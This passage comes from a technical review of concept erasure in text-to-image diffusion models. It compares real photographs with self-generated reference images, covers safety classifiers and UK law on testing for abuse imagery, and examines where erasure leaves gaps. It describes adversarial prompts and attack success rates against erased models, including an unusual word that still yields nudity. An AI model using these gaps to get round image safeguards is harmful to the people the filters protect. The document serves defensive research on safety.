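Filtering probably changed the generated set only slightly. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) started from 1,100 images generated with the prompt "A photo of nudity", and its classifier found nudity in all but 27. A scraped dataset could easily contain more mislabelled pictures than that.

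Li and colleagues do not give the number of photographs either, and the number of images can affect the results. When *Beyond Text Prompts* used 200 generated images instead of 100 to erase guns, its score for preserving related concepts rose from 74.6% to 92.1%.

The generated images and the photographs may also differ in subject matter. The generated images came from a prompt containing "nudity", which was also the word used in training. The photographs came from a dataset with categories such as "porn" and "sexy", and the paper does not specify which categories were used for training. Such a dataset could include both a close-up of a sexual act and a clothed person in a suggestive pose, neither of which is a good example of nudity in general.

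Li and colleagues also support their choice with two t-SNE plots, which place images on a plane so that those with similar features tend to lie close together. The first plot compares photographs labelled "porn" with images generated from "a photo of porn", and the second compares photographs labelled "porn" or "sexy" with images generated from "a photo of nudity". In both plots, the real and generated images are distributed differently, and they conclude that the dataset does not fully match what the model has learned.

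The plots show that the two sets differ, but differences in lighting, framing or image quality could produce the same pattern, and the second plot compares images of different subjects. Finding out which set is the better guide would require comparing both with the nude images that models still produce after erasure. Li and colleagues had collected such images for their comparison of text and generated pictures, but did not compare them with photographs.

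No one seems to have replicated the comparison in 2025 or 2026. Later papers used generated images without testing real photographs. *Beyond Text Prompts* uses 200 per concept, and *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* keeps 1,000. Even the result for generated images has not held up well, since both later tests of Co-Erasing on nudity found far more successful attacks than the original experiment did. Detectors and training details thus seem to affect the score more than the source of the images did in that experiment.

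### Erasure with four photographs

Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, argue for using real photographs. Their standard for erasure is a model retrained from scratch on the original data without any image that contains the concept. By this standard, the best reference images are the ones that retraining would leave out, because the original model learned the concept from them.

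This goal differs from that of Li and colleagues, who want the model to stop producing the concept. Retraining has some appeal as a standard for a cartoon character or a landmark, because it also determines what the model should draw instead. It is less convincing for nudity, because Friedrich and colleagues found that a model trained without any unsafe images can still produce them.

Fuchi and Takagi could not compare their results with a retrained model, because retraining is too expensive and the CLIP text encoder's training data is not public. Their reference images are four photographs, which need not come from the training data.

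Their method changes only the text encoder and leaves the denoising network alone. It adds noise to the photographs, pairs them with captions such as "a photo of a" followed by the concept's name, and updates the encoder to increase the ordinary training loss:

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon(z_t, c_\phi(y)) \rVert^2$$

Here c_φ(y) is the encoder's output for the caption y. The network receives noisy versions of the photographs as input, as in TICoE, but no frozen model supplies a target. Training instead makes the encoder worse at helping the network denoise these photographs. It goes through the four photographs four or five times, two at a time, for a total of eight to ten updates, and takes less than ten seconds.

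This was enough to erase objects from images generated with simple prompts. Fuchi and Takagi erased ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and generated 100 images of each. A classifier recognised the object in 2.6% of the images on average, compared with 85% before erasure. The rate was highest for golf balls, at 15%, and was 0% for churches and parachutes, although the paper also shows examples in which erasing these two failed. The paper doesn't test adversarial attacks, so it is unclear whether photographs would do as well as generated images in the tests used on Co-Erasing.

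The same experiment raises some doubt about how well researchers know the model's distribution. The classifier found a parachute in all 100 of the unmodified model's images, whereas Li and colleagues rarely got one from nearly the same prompt. The model version, the missing "a" in the prompt or the strictness of the judge might explain the difference. If such details matter this much, two research groups could draw reference images "from the model" and get quite different sets.

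Fuchi and Takagi also varied the number of photographs when erasing the Eiffel Tower. The tower remained clearly recognisable when they used random noise instead of photographs. It was hard to make out in some images with two photographs, and had mostly disappeared after four updates with four. The content of the reference images therefore matters, and Fuchi and Takagi take this as a sign that the images need to be diverse.

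Fuchi and Takagi then replaced the four photographs with four images generated by Stable Diffusion. Prompts for the Eiffel Tower had produced other towers after training on photographs, but after training on generated images they produced ordinary buildings, and some pictures were hard to interpret. The researchers prefer the other towers because they are closer in meaning to the Eiffel Tower, but acknowledge that this judgment is largely subjective.

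The comparison covers one landmark, with four images from each source and no scores. The two erasures may also differ in strength. The loss has no upper limit, so the output can keep changing with every update, and the generated images may have changed the encoder more in the same number of steps. Stopping earlier might have produced towers in both cases.

This result does not contradict the Co-Erasing result. Li and colleagues counted how often nudity remained and measured quality on everyday captions, neither of which shows what the model draws in place of the erased concept. Generated images could be better for removing a concept even if photographs leave a more sensible replacement.

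### Designing a fair test

A fair test would change only the source of the images. Researchers could caption each photograph and generate one image from each caption, so that both sets have similar subjects, poses and settings. A third set, generated from the plain prompt "a photo of nudity", would help explain any difference. If both generated sets work better for erasure than the photographs, it matters that the images come from the model. If only the third set does, the advantage comes from what the plain prompt tends to produce.

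All the sets should have the same size, resolution and filter, and the filter should not be the detector that scores the results. Each set should go through training with and without refinement. The comparison should also include a model trained on text alone, using a good list of words. In the tests by Li and colleagues, ten words without images did better than one word with photographs on both attack success rate and FID.

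Repeating each run five times, with new images and a new random seed, would show how much the results vary by chance. If the attack success rate had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across repeated runs, five runs per condition would usually be enough to detect a 10-point difference. *Beyond Text Prompts* reports 121 minutes for one Co-Erasing run, so testing three sets of images, with and without refinement, would take 30 runs and only about 60 hours on one graphics card.

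Test prompts also need careful selection, because a prompt that rarely produces nudity in the original model is a poor test of whether erasure worked. Kil and colleagues ran the 142 nudity prompts from *To Generate or Not* through the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, and their judge found a full violation in only 33.1% of the results. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* avoids this problem by generating five images per prompt with the original model and keeping only prompts for which all five show the concept. It then picks 200 of these at random for each concept and uses 200 everyday captions to check general image quality.

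Such screening removes prompts that produce the concept only occasionally, which are the ones where photographs might cover something that generated images miss. The test should therefore report a separate score for indirect prompts and another for several kinds of attack. The judge should also count meaningless images separately.

Stronger erasure usually damages ordinary pictures more, so comparing generated images and photographs at a single setting each could mislead. Researchers could vary the guidance strength η and compare attack success rates at equal FID. They should also run the test on both Co-Erasing and TICoE, and on objects, styles and nudity. If the matching argument is right, generated images should have their largest advantage in TICoE, on prompts similar to the one that produced them, and a smaller advantage or none on indirect prompts. An equally large advantage everywhere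 would suggest a simpler cause, such as poor photographs.

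## When are real photographs the better source?

Erasure changes what a model produces, so that model's own images are natural examples to use. Other image-safety tasks depend on how things look in the real world. A nudity detector must recognise real bodies, and a model that has learned to draw one particular dog should still draw other dogs properly. The clearest evidence on such tasks comes from image classification, where researchers can train classifiers on generated images and test them on photographs.

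### Generated images against the generator's own training data

Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) objected in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* that earlier studies had often compared images generated for a particular task with photographs not selected for it. They therefore compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with photographs selected from LAION-2B, the two billion captioned web images it was trained on. They generated images by having a language model write captions around each class name and giving those captions to Stable Diffusion. They found photographs by searching LAION-2B for captions that contained the class name, or by using CLIP to find pictures and captions with a similar meaning. They kept the 30% of each set that best matched the class name and fine-tuned a CLIP image encoder separately on each set.

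The gap was large for recognising types of aircraft. Geng and colleagues obtained the accuracies below by training and testing a simple classifier on the encoder's features for the benchmark's own photographs.

| Images used to fine-tune the encoder | Number of images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64.9 |
| Generated | 139,000 | 68.7 |
| Generated | 250,000 | 70.7 |
| Generated | 500,000 | about 72 |
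| Photographs | 15,000 | about 72 |
| Photographs | 139,000 | 82.7 |

On the other four tasks (general objects, textures, cars and flowers), photographs also did at least as well as the same number of generated images. For objects, cars and flowers, generated images lowered zero-shot accuracy, which is how often CLIP picks the right class name without further training.

The two middle cases in the table also differ in zero-shot accuracy. The encoder trained on 15,000 photographs reached 39.5%, while the one trained on 500,000 generated images reached only 28.9%. Geng and colleagues suggest that the generated aircraft looked enough like aircraft to improve the encoder's features but had the wrong identifying details. For example, an Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but the generated A320s often did not.

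They also tested whether the problem was how Stable Diffusion renders pictures or what the pictures show. They added noise to the photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it, which kept the subject and layout but introduced the generator's typical flaws. For aircraft, even light treatment lowered accuracy. But photographs treated at half the maximum noise strength still trained a better classifier than fully generated images, so the content of the pictures matters too. An erasure experiment could use the same treatment to help separate these two factors.

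### What a generator can and cannot add

Geng and colleagues base their argument on the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory. Let W be some facts about the world, D the training images, G the trained generator and X the images it produces. If the prompts and the random noise contain no information about W, then

$$I(W; X) \le I(W; G) \le I(W; D)$$

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a generator has learned from 100 photographs of a rare aircraft, none taken from below. It can draw the aircraft from below a thousand times, but these pictures are guesses based on other aircraft, so no number of them will reveal where the landing gear is.

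In practice, some information comes from outside the generator's original training data. Stable Diffusion's text encoder was trained on a different dataset, and a language model that writes the prompts may add details about aircraft that the image captions lacked. Developers can also fine-tune the generator on new photographs. Geng and colleagues cite an earlier study that fine-tuned a generator on medical images. The generated images trained a better classifier than medical images retrieved from LAION, presumably because of the medical images used for fine-tuning.

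The inequality also doesn't determine which images are more useful for training. The CLIP encoder that Geng and colleagues fine-tuned had already learned from LAION-2B, so the retrieved photographs gave it little or no new information. They probably helped because they concentrated the training on aircraft. Generated images can also do this, and they give developers more control. A developer can request equal numbers of images for every class, whereas Geng and colleagues had to cap the common classes among their photographs. A developer can also request combinations that photographs rarely show.

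Generated images also have the advantage of volume, since a search through two billion images found only 139,000 usable pictures of aircraft. But adding more generated images does not always help. Zero-shot accuracy on textures rose from 56.3% to 59.6% with 110,000 generated images, then declined when Geng and colleagues added more.

The information limit is a weaker objection to using self-generated images for erasure, because these images need to show the model's output rather than the real world.

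### Where generated images helped

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, studied what happens as the number of generated images grows. They made 54 synthetic versions of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with 1.3 million images in each. The versions differed in the generator (Stable Diffusion or Google's Imagen and Muse), the prompts and the guidance scale. Fan and colleagues trained classifiers only on generated images and measured the loss L on real photographs. Between 125,000 and 4 million training images, it followed a power law in the number of images D:

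$$L \propto D^{-k}$$

A larger k means additional images help more. At k = 0.1, ten times as many images would reduce the loss by 21%, and at k = 0.2 by 37%. Weaker guidance and more varied prompts raised k because they made the generated images more diverse. Real photographs still had a clearly larger k than the best generated set, and Fan and colleagues attribute the remaining gap mainly to concepts the generators could not draw.

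Generated images could beat photographs as training data when the test consisted of sketches and other artistic renditions. The generators were trained on far more than ImageNet, probably including many drawings, so this result is consistent with the information limit. Fan and colleagues also recommend generated images when fewer than about 500,000 ImageNet photographs are available.

Results conflict on whether adding generated images to real ones helps. Fan and colleagues found that it usually improved CLIP models trained from scratch. When Geng and colleagues added generated aircraft to their 139,000 photographs, the model was less accurate than one trained on the photographs alone. Errors in small details probably do more harm when a model must distinguish one aircraft from another than when it is learning about images in general.

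### Newer generators

These experiments used generators from 2022 and 2023. Generated images have improved greatly since then, but they have not become more useful as training data. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen open generators released between 2022 and 2025, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX and Qwen-Image. They used each generator to make 500 images per class for 200 ImageNet classes, trained a classifier on those images and tested it on photographs. When the prompt was just the class name, images from newer generators tended to produce worse classifiers, even though those generators followed prompts better.

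Object detectors trained on the same images also performed worse. Average precision, which measures how accurately a detector finds and locates objects, was 20.2 after training on photographs, 11.9 with images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 6.5 with images from a 2024 version of FLUX.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues conclude that newer generators produce a narrow range of attractive pictures from a short prompt. Detailed captions helped considerably, but a language model had written them by looking at the real training photographs. Part of the improvement therefore depended on having the photographs that the generated images were supposed to replace.

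Adamkiewicz and colleagues used a guidance scale of 2.0, which may have put some generators at a disadvantage, since Fan and colleagues had found that the best range differed widely between models. Tuning the scale for each generator might reduce the decline, though the choice of scale is unlikely to explain why captions made such a difference.

Even with detailed captions, fine texture remained poor. Some of this loss comes from the generators' autoencoders. Adamkiewicz and colleagues showed this by passing the real photographs through the autoencoders of three generators and training classifiers on the results. With Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder, accuracy fell only from 73.0% to 70.5%, but for classifiers given only the images' fine detail, it fell from 51.6% to 37.6%. FLUX's newer autoencoder did no better.

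The erasure methods TICoE and VisualErase pass their reference images through an autoencoder, which loses much of a photograph's fine detail. A photograph's more realistic texture is therefore probably little help in these methods, and any advantage would have to come mainly from what it depicts. Co-Erasing instead gives the reference image to CLIP's encoder without first compressing it into a latent.

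A more recent experiment controls for subject matter. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) starts from 10,400 ImageNet photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear. A vision-language model captioned every photograph, and several current generators produced new pictures from the captions. A classifier could still easily tell the photographs from the generated pictures, although people found this much harder. The paper takes this as a sign that generated data does not fully capture the real distribution. But the classifier could be detecting compression or faint traces of the autoencoder, neither of which would make the pictures bad examples of the animals they show.

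### Keeping a category intact during fine-tuning

Photographs have also worked better than generated images for preserving a generator's existing abilities. If developers fine-tune a generator on a few pictures of one dog, it may start to produce that dog whenever someone asks for any dog. To counter this, developers often add pictures of other dogs, called regularisation images, to the training data.

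*Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2022), which introduced the fine-tuning method Custom Diffusion, compares real and generated images in this role. The model learned the new concept about equally well with either, but with generated images it had a higher kernel inception distance (KID), a measure similar to FID for which lower is also better. It also produced oversaturated pictures for the plain prompt "a dog". The paper links this to Custom Diffusion's high learning rate, and notes that DreamBooth, an earlier method with a lower rate, also uses generated images.

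KID favours photographs here because it measures how far the model's output is from real images. The oversaturation is a more convincing sign of drift, an unintended change caused by the training signal. It probably arose because classifier-free guidance can oversaturate images, and ordinary diffusion training teaches a network to reproduce its training images, including their flaws. A model trained on oversaturated images learns to produce them even before guidance is applied again.

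Erasure methods can avoid this problem by training the model to match its frozen original on the preserved images rather than to reproduce them, as VisualErase does. Flaws in the images should then do less damage, so generated images are a safer choice for this kind of preservation than for ordinary fine-tuning.

### Safety classifiers need both

A safety classifier may have to check photographs that users upload as well as pictures that a generator returns. *UnsafeBench* (2024) provides 10,000 human-labeled images for testing such classifiers. The real images come from LAION-5B, and the generated ones come from Lexica, a gallery where people share pictures made with models such as Stable Diffusion. When the researchers plotted the images' embeddings, the two groups formed separate clusters. The generated images were also noisier and more complex on average.

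Some of this difference may come from the choice of subjects, since people who post to a gallery select their pictures and may prefer fantasy art to ordinary scenes. But the generated images of bears and big cats in the 2026 experiment had the same captions as the photographs, and a classifier could still tell the two apart. A detector trained on only one source may therefore behave differently on the other.

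In ordinary object recognition, Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that classifiers trained on photographs recognised generated objects fairly well, while classifiers trained on images generated from class names did poorly on photographs. If safety classifiers behave similarly, photographs are the better source when only one is available. But recognition of nudity or violence may transfer less well than recognition of a type of animal, because generators can produce distorted bodies and styles that are rare in photographs.

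Even a modest loss of accuracy matters for a filter. If a detector catches 95% of unsafe photographs but only 80% of unsafe generated images, it would appear to miss one unsafe image in 20 when tested on photographs, but would miss one in five of the unsafe images a generator produces.

Carelessly combining generated images and photographs can also teach a classifier to recognise an image's source instead of whether it is unsafe. If 90% of the unsafe training images are generated and 90% of the safe ones are photographs, a classifier can label 90% of the training images correctly by recognising which are generated. It would then tend to flag harmless generated images and pass unsafe photographs. Developers can prevent this by including safe and unsafe examples from both sources in similar proportions, and by reporting error rates for each source separately. Even then, the classifier will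 make mistakes, which matters when developers use it to clean a set of reference images.

### Consent

Photographs used for erasing or detecting nudity show real people. Li and colleagues used sexual images scraped from the web, and such images don't come with proof that the people in them agreed to publication, let alone to use in training. Researchers can't assume that the website checked for consent. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires the government to review the role of internet services in verifying the age and consent of people in pornographic content, and to publish a report within a year of the Act's passage.

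Generated images reduce this problem because developers don't have to collect photographs of identifiable people, although the generator may have learned from such photographs. The problem remains when a generated image shows a real person. According to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026), it has been a criminal offence since 6 February 2026 to create an intimate image of an adult, or ask someone to create one, without consent or a reasonable belief in consent. A developer who generated nude pictures of a named celebrity as reference images could therefore break the law, even if the purpose was to stop a model from producing such pictures.

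### When neither source is lawful

For child sexual abuse imagery, UK law rules out both real photographs and generated images as sources. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) states that creating, possessing or distributing such images is illegal, including when AI generates them. The law covers photographs and "pseudo-photographs", which are images that appear to be photographs, however they were made.

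The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledges that these offences also block companies from directly testing whether a model can produce such material, or expose them to significant legal risk if they do, so they cannot verify whether their safeguards work. It describes the same difficulty for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 is meant to change this. Since 29 June 2026, it has allowed the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to the relevant offences. The section does not itself authorise anyone, and Parliament must approve the regulations before they take effect. No regulations seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

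The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, make breaches punishable by a fine, and allow the government to suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it expects only a small number of organisations to be authorised. AISI is helping to design safeguards that prevent leaks, limit what testers may do and protect their wellbeing.

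The Act defines the permitted activities as testing whether a technology may have been made or adapted to create prohibited material, or can be used to create it. Activities "in connection with" such testing also count, but the definition does not mention training a model on the resulting images. Even an authorised tester could not assume that the defence would cover a set of reference images for concept erasure.

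Section 72 separately makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator designed for child sexual abuse imagery, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Sections 73 and 74 do the same for Northern Ireland and Scotland. None of the three had come into force by August 2026. The UK government says the offence targets people who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers.

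## Which parts of a concept do generated images leave out?

Even when developers can lawfully generate reference images, the images may show only part of a concept. A set of church pictures may contain many spires and no interiors, and a model trained on it to stop drawing churches may still draw interiors. The images lack variety because a single prompt describes one kind of picture, guidance favours pictures typical of the prompt, and a small sample misses rare ones.

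### How rare forms disappear

Li and colleagues used a single template for each concept, such as "a photo of church" or "a painting drawn by Picasso". Starting a prompt with "a photo of" makes drawings and statues less likely, and generating more images doesn't correct this. When the plain parachute prompt mostly failed, they added phrases that favour parachutes in the air or on a person. The test prompts also include a child's toy parachute and a close-up of parachute fabric, which are probably missing from images generated this way.

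Guidance makes the generated images even less varied. Suppose that without guidance, 90% of a model's images of a concept show its common form and 10% show a rare form. If guidance squares these relative weights, the ratio changes from 9:1 to 81:1, and the rare form's share falls to about 1.2%. A set of 200 images would then contain two or three examples of the rare form instead of 20. If training makes 1,000 updates with one random image each, about 12 would use the rare form instead of 100.

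Squaring is a simplification. In theory, guidance with scale ω aims for the distribution

$$P_{\text{guided}}(x) \propto P(x)\,P(c \mid x)^{\omega}$$

This is ESD's formula with the sign of the exponent reversed. It squares the shares only if ω is 2 and the model draws both forms equally often without a prompt. In general, the effect depends on how strongly the model associates each form with the word, so guidance can make a rare form more common. But if the model associates interiors with "church" half as strongly as exteriors, guidance at ω = 7.5 divides the ratio of interiors to exteriors by 2^6.5, or about 90, so a 10% share of interiors would fall to about 0.1%. Real samplers follow the formula only roughly, because they combine predictions for noisy images.

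A set of generated images can also miss rare forms by chance. If a form makes up 0.5% of a model's output, the probability that 200 images include no example of it is 0.995^200, or about 37%. With 600 images the probability falls to 5%, and generating them takes ten minutes at the speed Li and colleagues report. But if guidance has already squared the weights, the form's share is about 0.0025%, and a 95% chance of getting at least one example requires about 120,000 images.

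Lowering the guidance scale or varying the prompts would add more variety than generating extra images. Fan and colleagues found that both changes made generated training data more diverse. Later steps can reduce that variety, since a filter may discard unusual images and repeated training on a model's own output tends to make that output more uniform.

### Evidence from Co-Erasing

Li and colleagues tried sets of 1, 10, 50, 100 and 200 images. They chose 200 for nudity and for objects, and 50 for painters' styles. A style may need fewer examples because it affects the whole of every picture. For nudity, 200 gave the best balance between erasure and image quality, but it was the largest number they tried. They did not test the effect of varying the prompts, because the images for each concept came from the same template.

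Parts of some objects still appeared after erasure. Li and colleagues suspect that these features are only loosely connected with the object's name, so the reference images lacked them and training did not remove them. They did not check the reference images for these features. Even if the images contained every feature, refinement could cause the same failures, because it uses the object's name to select the relevant parts of each image. In their church example, refinement concentrates on the cross and the Gothic windows, so an image of a plain chapel with neither might contribute little.

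Li and colleagues also conclude that generated images carry a broader meaning than the prompt that produced them. They had a language model list expressions related to nudity, then found the five that best matched each of several generated images. The matches for the four images they show include 13 different phrases, among them "fine art nude", "body as sculpture" and "nude in motion".

The test can't show much about coverage, because every phrase on the list related to nudity and any image would have retrieved five of them. "Emotive nudity" came up for all four images, and many of the other phrases concern art or posing. Li and colleagues had also refined the images with the word "nudity" before the search, so the word influenced the matches. Running the same search with the word alone, with photographs and with unrelated pictures would show how much of the range of matches comes from the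 generated images.

The narrow templates did little harm on ordinary test prompts. After Co-Erasing, none of the plain prompts for churches or parachutes produced the object, even though some described church interiors, ruins or the toy parachute. Nearly all of these prompts name the object, and Co-Erasing trains on the name as well as the images. Gaps in the images should matter more when a prompt leaves the name out.

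### Training on varied prompts

*A Concept is More Than a Word* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Diversified Unlearning, which treats a concept as a distribution of situations in which it can appear. It extends existing erasure methods by training with about 20 prompts instead of one keyword. The method uses no reference images, but developers could generate a more varied set of them from the same prompts.

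A language model writes the contexts. To erase Barack Obama, for example, training pairs a prompt that describes him waving with one that describes "a man" waving. If k is the context, c the target concept and a the harmless alternative, the general objective is

$$\min_{\theta'}\;\mathbb{E}_{k}\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, k + c) - \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t, k + a) \rVert^2$$

Here θ is the original model and θ′ is the model being trained. Because the context is the same on both sides, training is less likely to change how the model draws waving.

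Pham and colleagues first generate several images from each candidate prompt and keep only the prompts whose images consistently show the concept. This check would have detected the parachute problem. It also discards prompts that produce the concept only occasionally, which introduces a new bias towards typical forms.

The paper's most informative experiment erased five kinds of object at once and tested different types of prompt. The figures are the share of test images in which the erased object was not among a classifier's top five guesses, so higher is better.

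| Test prompt | ESD, keyword only (%) | ESD, varied prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the object only | 93.4 | 69.2 |
| Object in a scene | 64.4 | 86.4 |
| Close-up | 77.4 | 85.4 |
| Medium distance | 69.8 | 81.0 |
| Far away | 72.2 | 88.6 |

Keyword training works best on the keyword alone and much less well once the prompt adds a setting. Training on varied prompts reverses this pattern. Pham and colleagues call the resulting loss on plain names minor, but it is 24 percentage points for ESD and 27 for AP, a similar method they also tested. Varied training prompts should probably still include the plain name.

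More elaborate prompts do not always improve erasure. When Pham and colleagues erased the actor Henry Cavill, moderately complex prompts gave the best results, and long descriptions with several people and a detailed setting weakened the erasure. They think the other elements dilute the signal from the actor's face. Varying the number of simple prompts from 5 to 50 made little difference.

Methods such as UCE calculate new weights directly from text vectors, and training them on whole prompts tends to erase the contexts too. For these methods, Pham and colleagues instead mix a little context into the vectors for the concept's name:

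$$\tau_{\text{mixed}} = \alpha\,\tau(c) + (1-\alpha)\,\overline{\tau(k)}$$

The bar denotes an average over contexts. α is set to 0.999, so the mixture is almost entirely the original name. When ten celebrities were erased, lowering α to 0.9 hardly improved erasure but reduced the score for preserving other celebrities from 24.4 to 13.1, which leaves little room to add variety by lowering α.

For nudity, the contexts were single words, as in "nudity man", "nudity portrait" and "nudity torso". NudeNet detections on the 4,703 risky prompts fell from 377 to 212 for ESD, from 355 to 172 for AP and from 253 to 196 for UCE, but rose from 39 to 49 for ACE, a newer method. Part of the improvement may come from the choice of layers to train. Pham and colleagues trained the cross-attention layers for nudity, whereas earlier work usually trains the other layers, and it is unclear whether they made the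 same change to the keyword versions.

### Dividing a broad concept into prototypes

A keyword describes violence particularly poorly, because violence can take the form of a bloody wound, a gunfight or a riot. In *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) use self-generated images to find these forms and then steer sampling away from them, without changing the model's weights.

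Each harmful concept has 400 prompts, and each prompt has a counterpart that removes only the concept. For instance, a nude in a dressing room becomes a person in casual clothes in the same room. The model generates four images from every prompt, using the same random seeds for both versions. CLIP's image encoder turns the images into vectors, and subtracting the vectors for the harmless images from those for the harmful ones leaves mainly the concept. Every pair of prompts yields 16 differences, or 6,400 for the whole concept.

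A clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts the differences into 16 groups and takes the average of each. Cai and colleagues call these averages prototypes. Since Stable Diffusion takes text, they then optimise a sequence of artificial word vectors for each prototype until CLIP's text encoder gives a similar result. When a user enters a prompt, the system selects the prototype p most similar to it and adds negative guidance:

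$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\varnothing} + \alpha\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_{\varnothing}) - \beta\,(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_{\varnothing})$$

In this formula α is the ordinary guidance scale and β the strength of the negative guidance.

Prototypes handle rare forms better than random sampling from a reference set does. In Co-Erasing, a form that makes up 1% of the images receives about 1% of the updates. A prototype applies at full strength whenever it matches the prompt, however few images produced it. But the form must be common and distinct enough to get its own cluster, or k-means will merge it into another one.

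On the same 4,703 prompts, a detector for inappropriate images flagged 40.1% of the unmodified model's pictures in the violence category and 5.8% with prototypes. Over all seven categories, which include hate, self-harm and illegal activity, the share fell from 35.6% to 5.2%. Two methods that change the model's weights came close, with ESD at 6.3% for violence and TRCE, a 2025 method, at 5.7% overall. The comparison therefore gives little support to the claim that a single signal fails on broad concepts, though Cai and colleagues took the ESD figures from an earlier paper and the settings may differ. Their system also pooled the prototypes of all seven categories, so the violence result does not come from the violence prototypes alone.

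Better support comes from varying the number of prototypes. Detections of both sexual and shocking content fell as the number rose from 1 to 16, but the images also matched their prompts less well, so stronger interference may explain some of the drop. With 32 or more prototypes, the images matched their prompts better again while detections stayed low, which is harder to explain unless finer coverage helps somewhat.

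Cai and colleagues interpreted the prototypes by finding the closest words in CLIP's vocabulary. For violence, these include "riots", "policeman", "robber" and "muaythai", but also "stadiums" and "bartender". Only one of the 12 violence prototypes listed is close to words for blood and injury, and none is close to a word for a gun, although the researchers name gunfights as a main form of violence. Four words describe a prototype only roughly, so one may still cover gunfights. For illegal activity, five of the 16 prototypes concern graffiti and none is close to a word for fraud. A method that compares pictures will tend to find graffiti because graffiti, unlike fraud, has an obvious look.

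Even good coverage may not be enough for such concepts. Kil and colleagues tested their method, which uses example images to steer sampling, on Stable Diffusion 3. With the method, 93.3% of images for sexual content were both safe and relevant to the prompt, compared with 40.0% for harassment. The gap was about as large without any protection, at 88.3% and 33.4%. For harassment, the method lowered full violations from 38.3% to 23.3%, but irrelevant images rose from 28.3% to 36.7% and became the more common failure. Adding examples of other kinds of harassment would not obviously make the images more relevant.

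### Forms that appear only under unusual prompts

Both remedies start with prompts that people or language models associate with the concept. They would probably miss nudity that the model produces for "rhodesian", because nobody would include that word among the prompts.

Pham and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem by erasing the video-game character Mario and then describing him without using his name. A vision-language model rated the results from 0 to 100 for how much they resembled him. With AP, varying the training prompts lowered the rating only from 38.1 to 33.8. In the main test, where most prompts contained the name, the rating fell from 12.7 to 8.6, a much larger relative reduction. All the training prompts included the name, so varying the contexts did not prepare the model for prompts without it. Training on descriptions as well might help, but only with the descriptions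 someone thought to include.

Prototype guidance depends on the text in a different way, because the system applies no negative guidance unless a prototype is similar enough to the user's prompt, whatever the image contains. Even so, the attack success rate on three sets of adversarial prompts was between 6.7% and 14.5%, compared with 63.8% to 91.3% for the unmodified model. Many adversarial prompts evidently remain close to a prototype in CLIP's text space. Also comparing the unfinished image with the image prototypes could catch some of those that don't.

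*SAGE* (2025) replaces the fixed list with repeated searches during training. In each cycle, a self-check starts from the concept's word and searches for related representations that the model has not yet unlearned. A self-erasure step then trains the model to unlearn them. Each search uses the model in its current state, so later cycles can find what earlier ones missed. Pham and colleagues group SAGE with methods based on adversarial training, which they say resist attacks better but often preserve other content less well.

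This search should reach further than a list of prompts, and guidance does not bias it towards typical pictures. But it still starts from a word, so it may miss a prompt that leads to nudity from a distant part of the text space. Enlarging the search region puts more harmless concepts at risk.

Another approach is to make the change independent of any prompt. *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (2024) compares the two kinds of erasure on a small diffusion model that draws handwritten digits. The researchers trained one version to draw other digits when asked for a zero. In the other, they weakened the ability to draw zeros by editing the weights with a task vector, a direction in weight space that corresponds to a learned ability. After the prompt-specific training, some unusual inputs still produced zeros with very high probability. The weight edit reduced that probability at every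 level of input complexity the researchers examined.

Ten digits are much simpler than the ways a person can appear undressed, so the size of the effect may not carry over to Stable Diffusion. But the result fits Xiang and colleagues' finding with VisualErase that training with an empty prompt nearly eliminated successful attacks that used no text. Such training no longer needs to anticipate the user's words, but it still needs either reference images that resemble what those words would produce or a change broad enough to affect forms that the images do not show.

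Developers could fill some of these gaps with the erased model's failures, such as the nude images that Li and colleagues collected after erasure. Adding these self-generated images to the reference set and training again would target forms of the concept that the original set missed. The images come from the most important prompts, those that still produce the concept after erasure.

This can only correct failures that someone has found. If an erased model produced no nudity on 4,703 prompts drawn at random from some population, one could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,570 prompts from that population would produce it. The estimate does not apply to a user who keeps searching until a prompt works.

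## Why can erasure with generated images damage unrelated concepts?

The generated church pictures that Li and colleagues used also show trees, and nothing in the basic training signal marks the church as the part to remove. *Beyond Text Prompts* calls this problem visual entanglement. A model trained on such images can lose concepts that developers wanted to keep.

### How trees enter the training signal

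In Co-Erasing, the reference image is part of the condition, so it shifts the frozen network's prediction towards everything it shows. Roughly, the shift is a sum of parts:

$$\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing) \approx d_{\text{church}} + d_{\text{trees}}$$

The ESD target subtracts η times the whole sum, so training moves the model away from trees as well as churches. Other prompts use the same weights, so images generated from a prompt for a park may also get worse.

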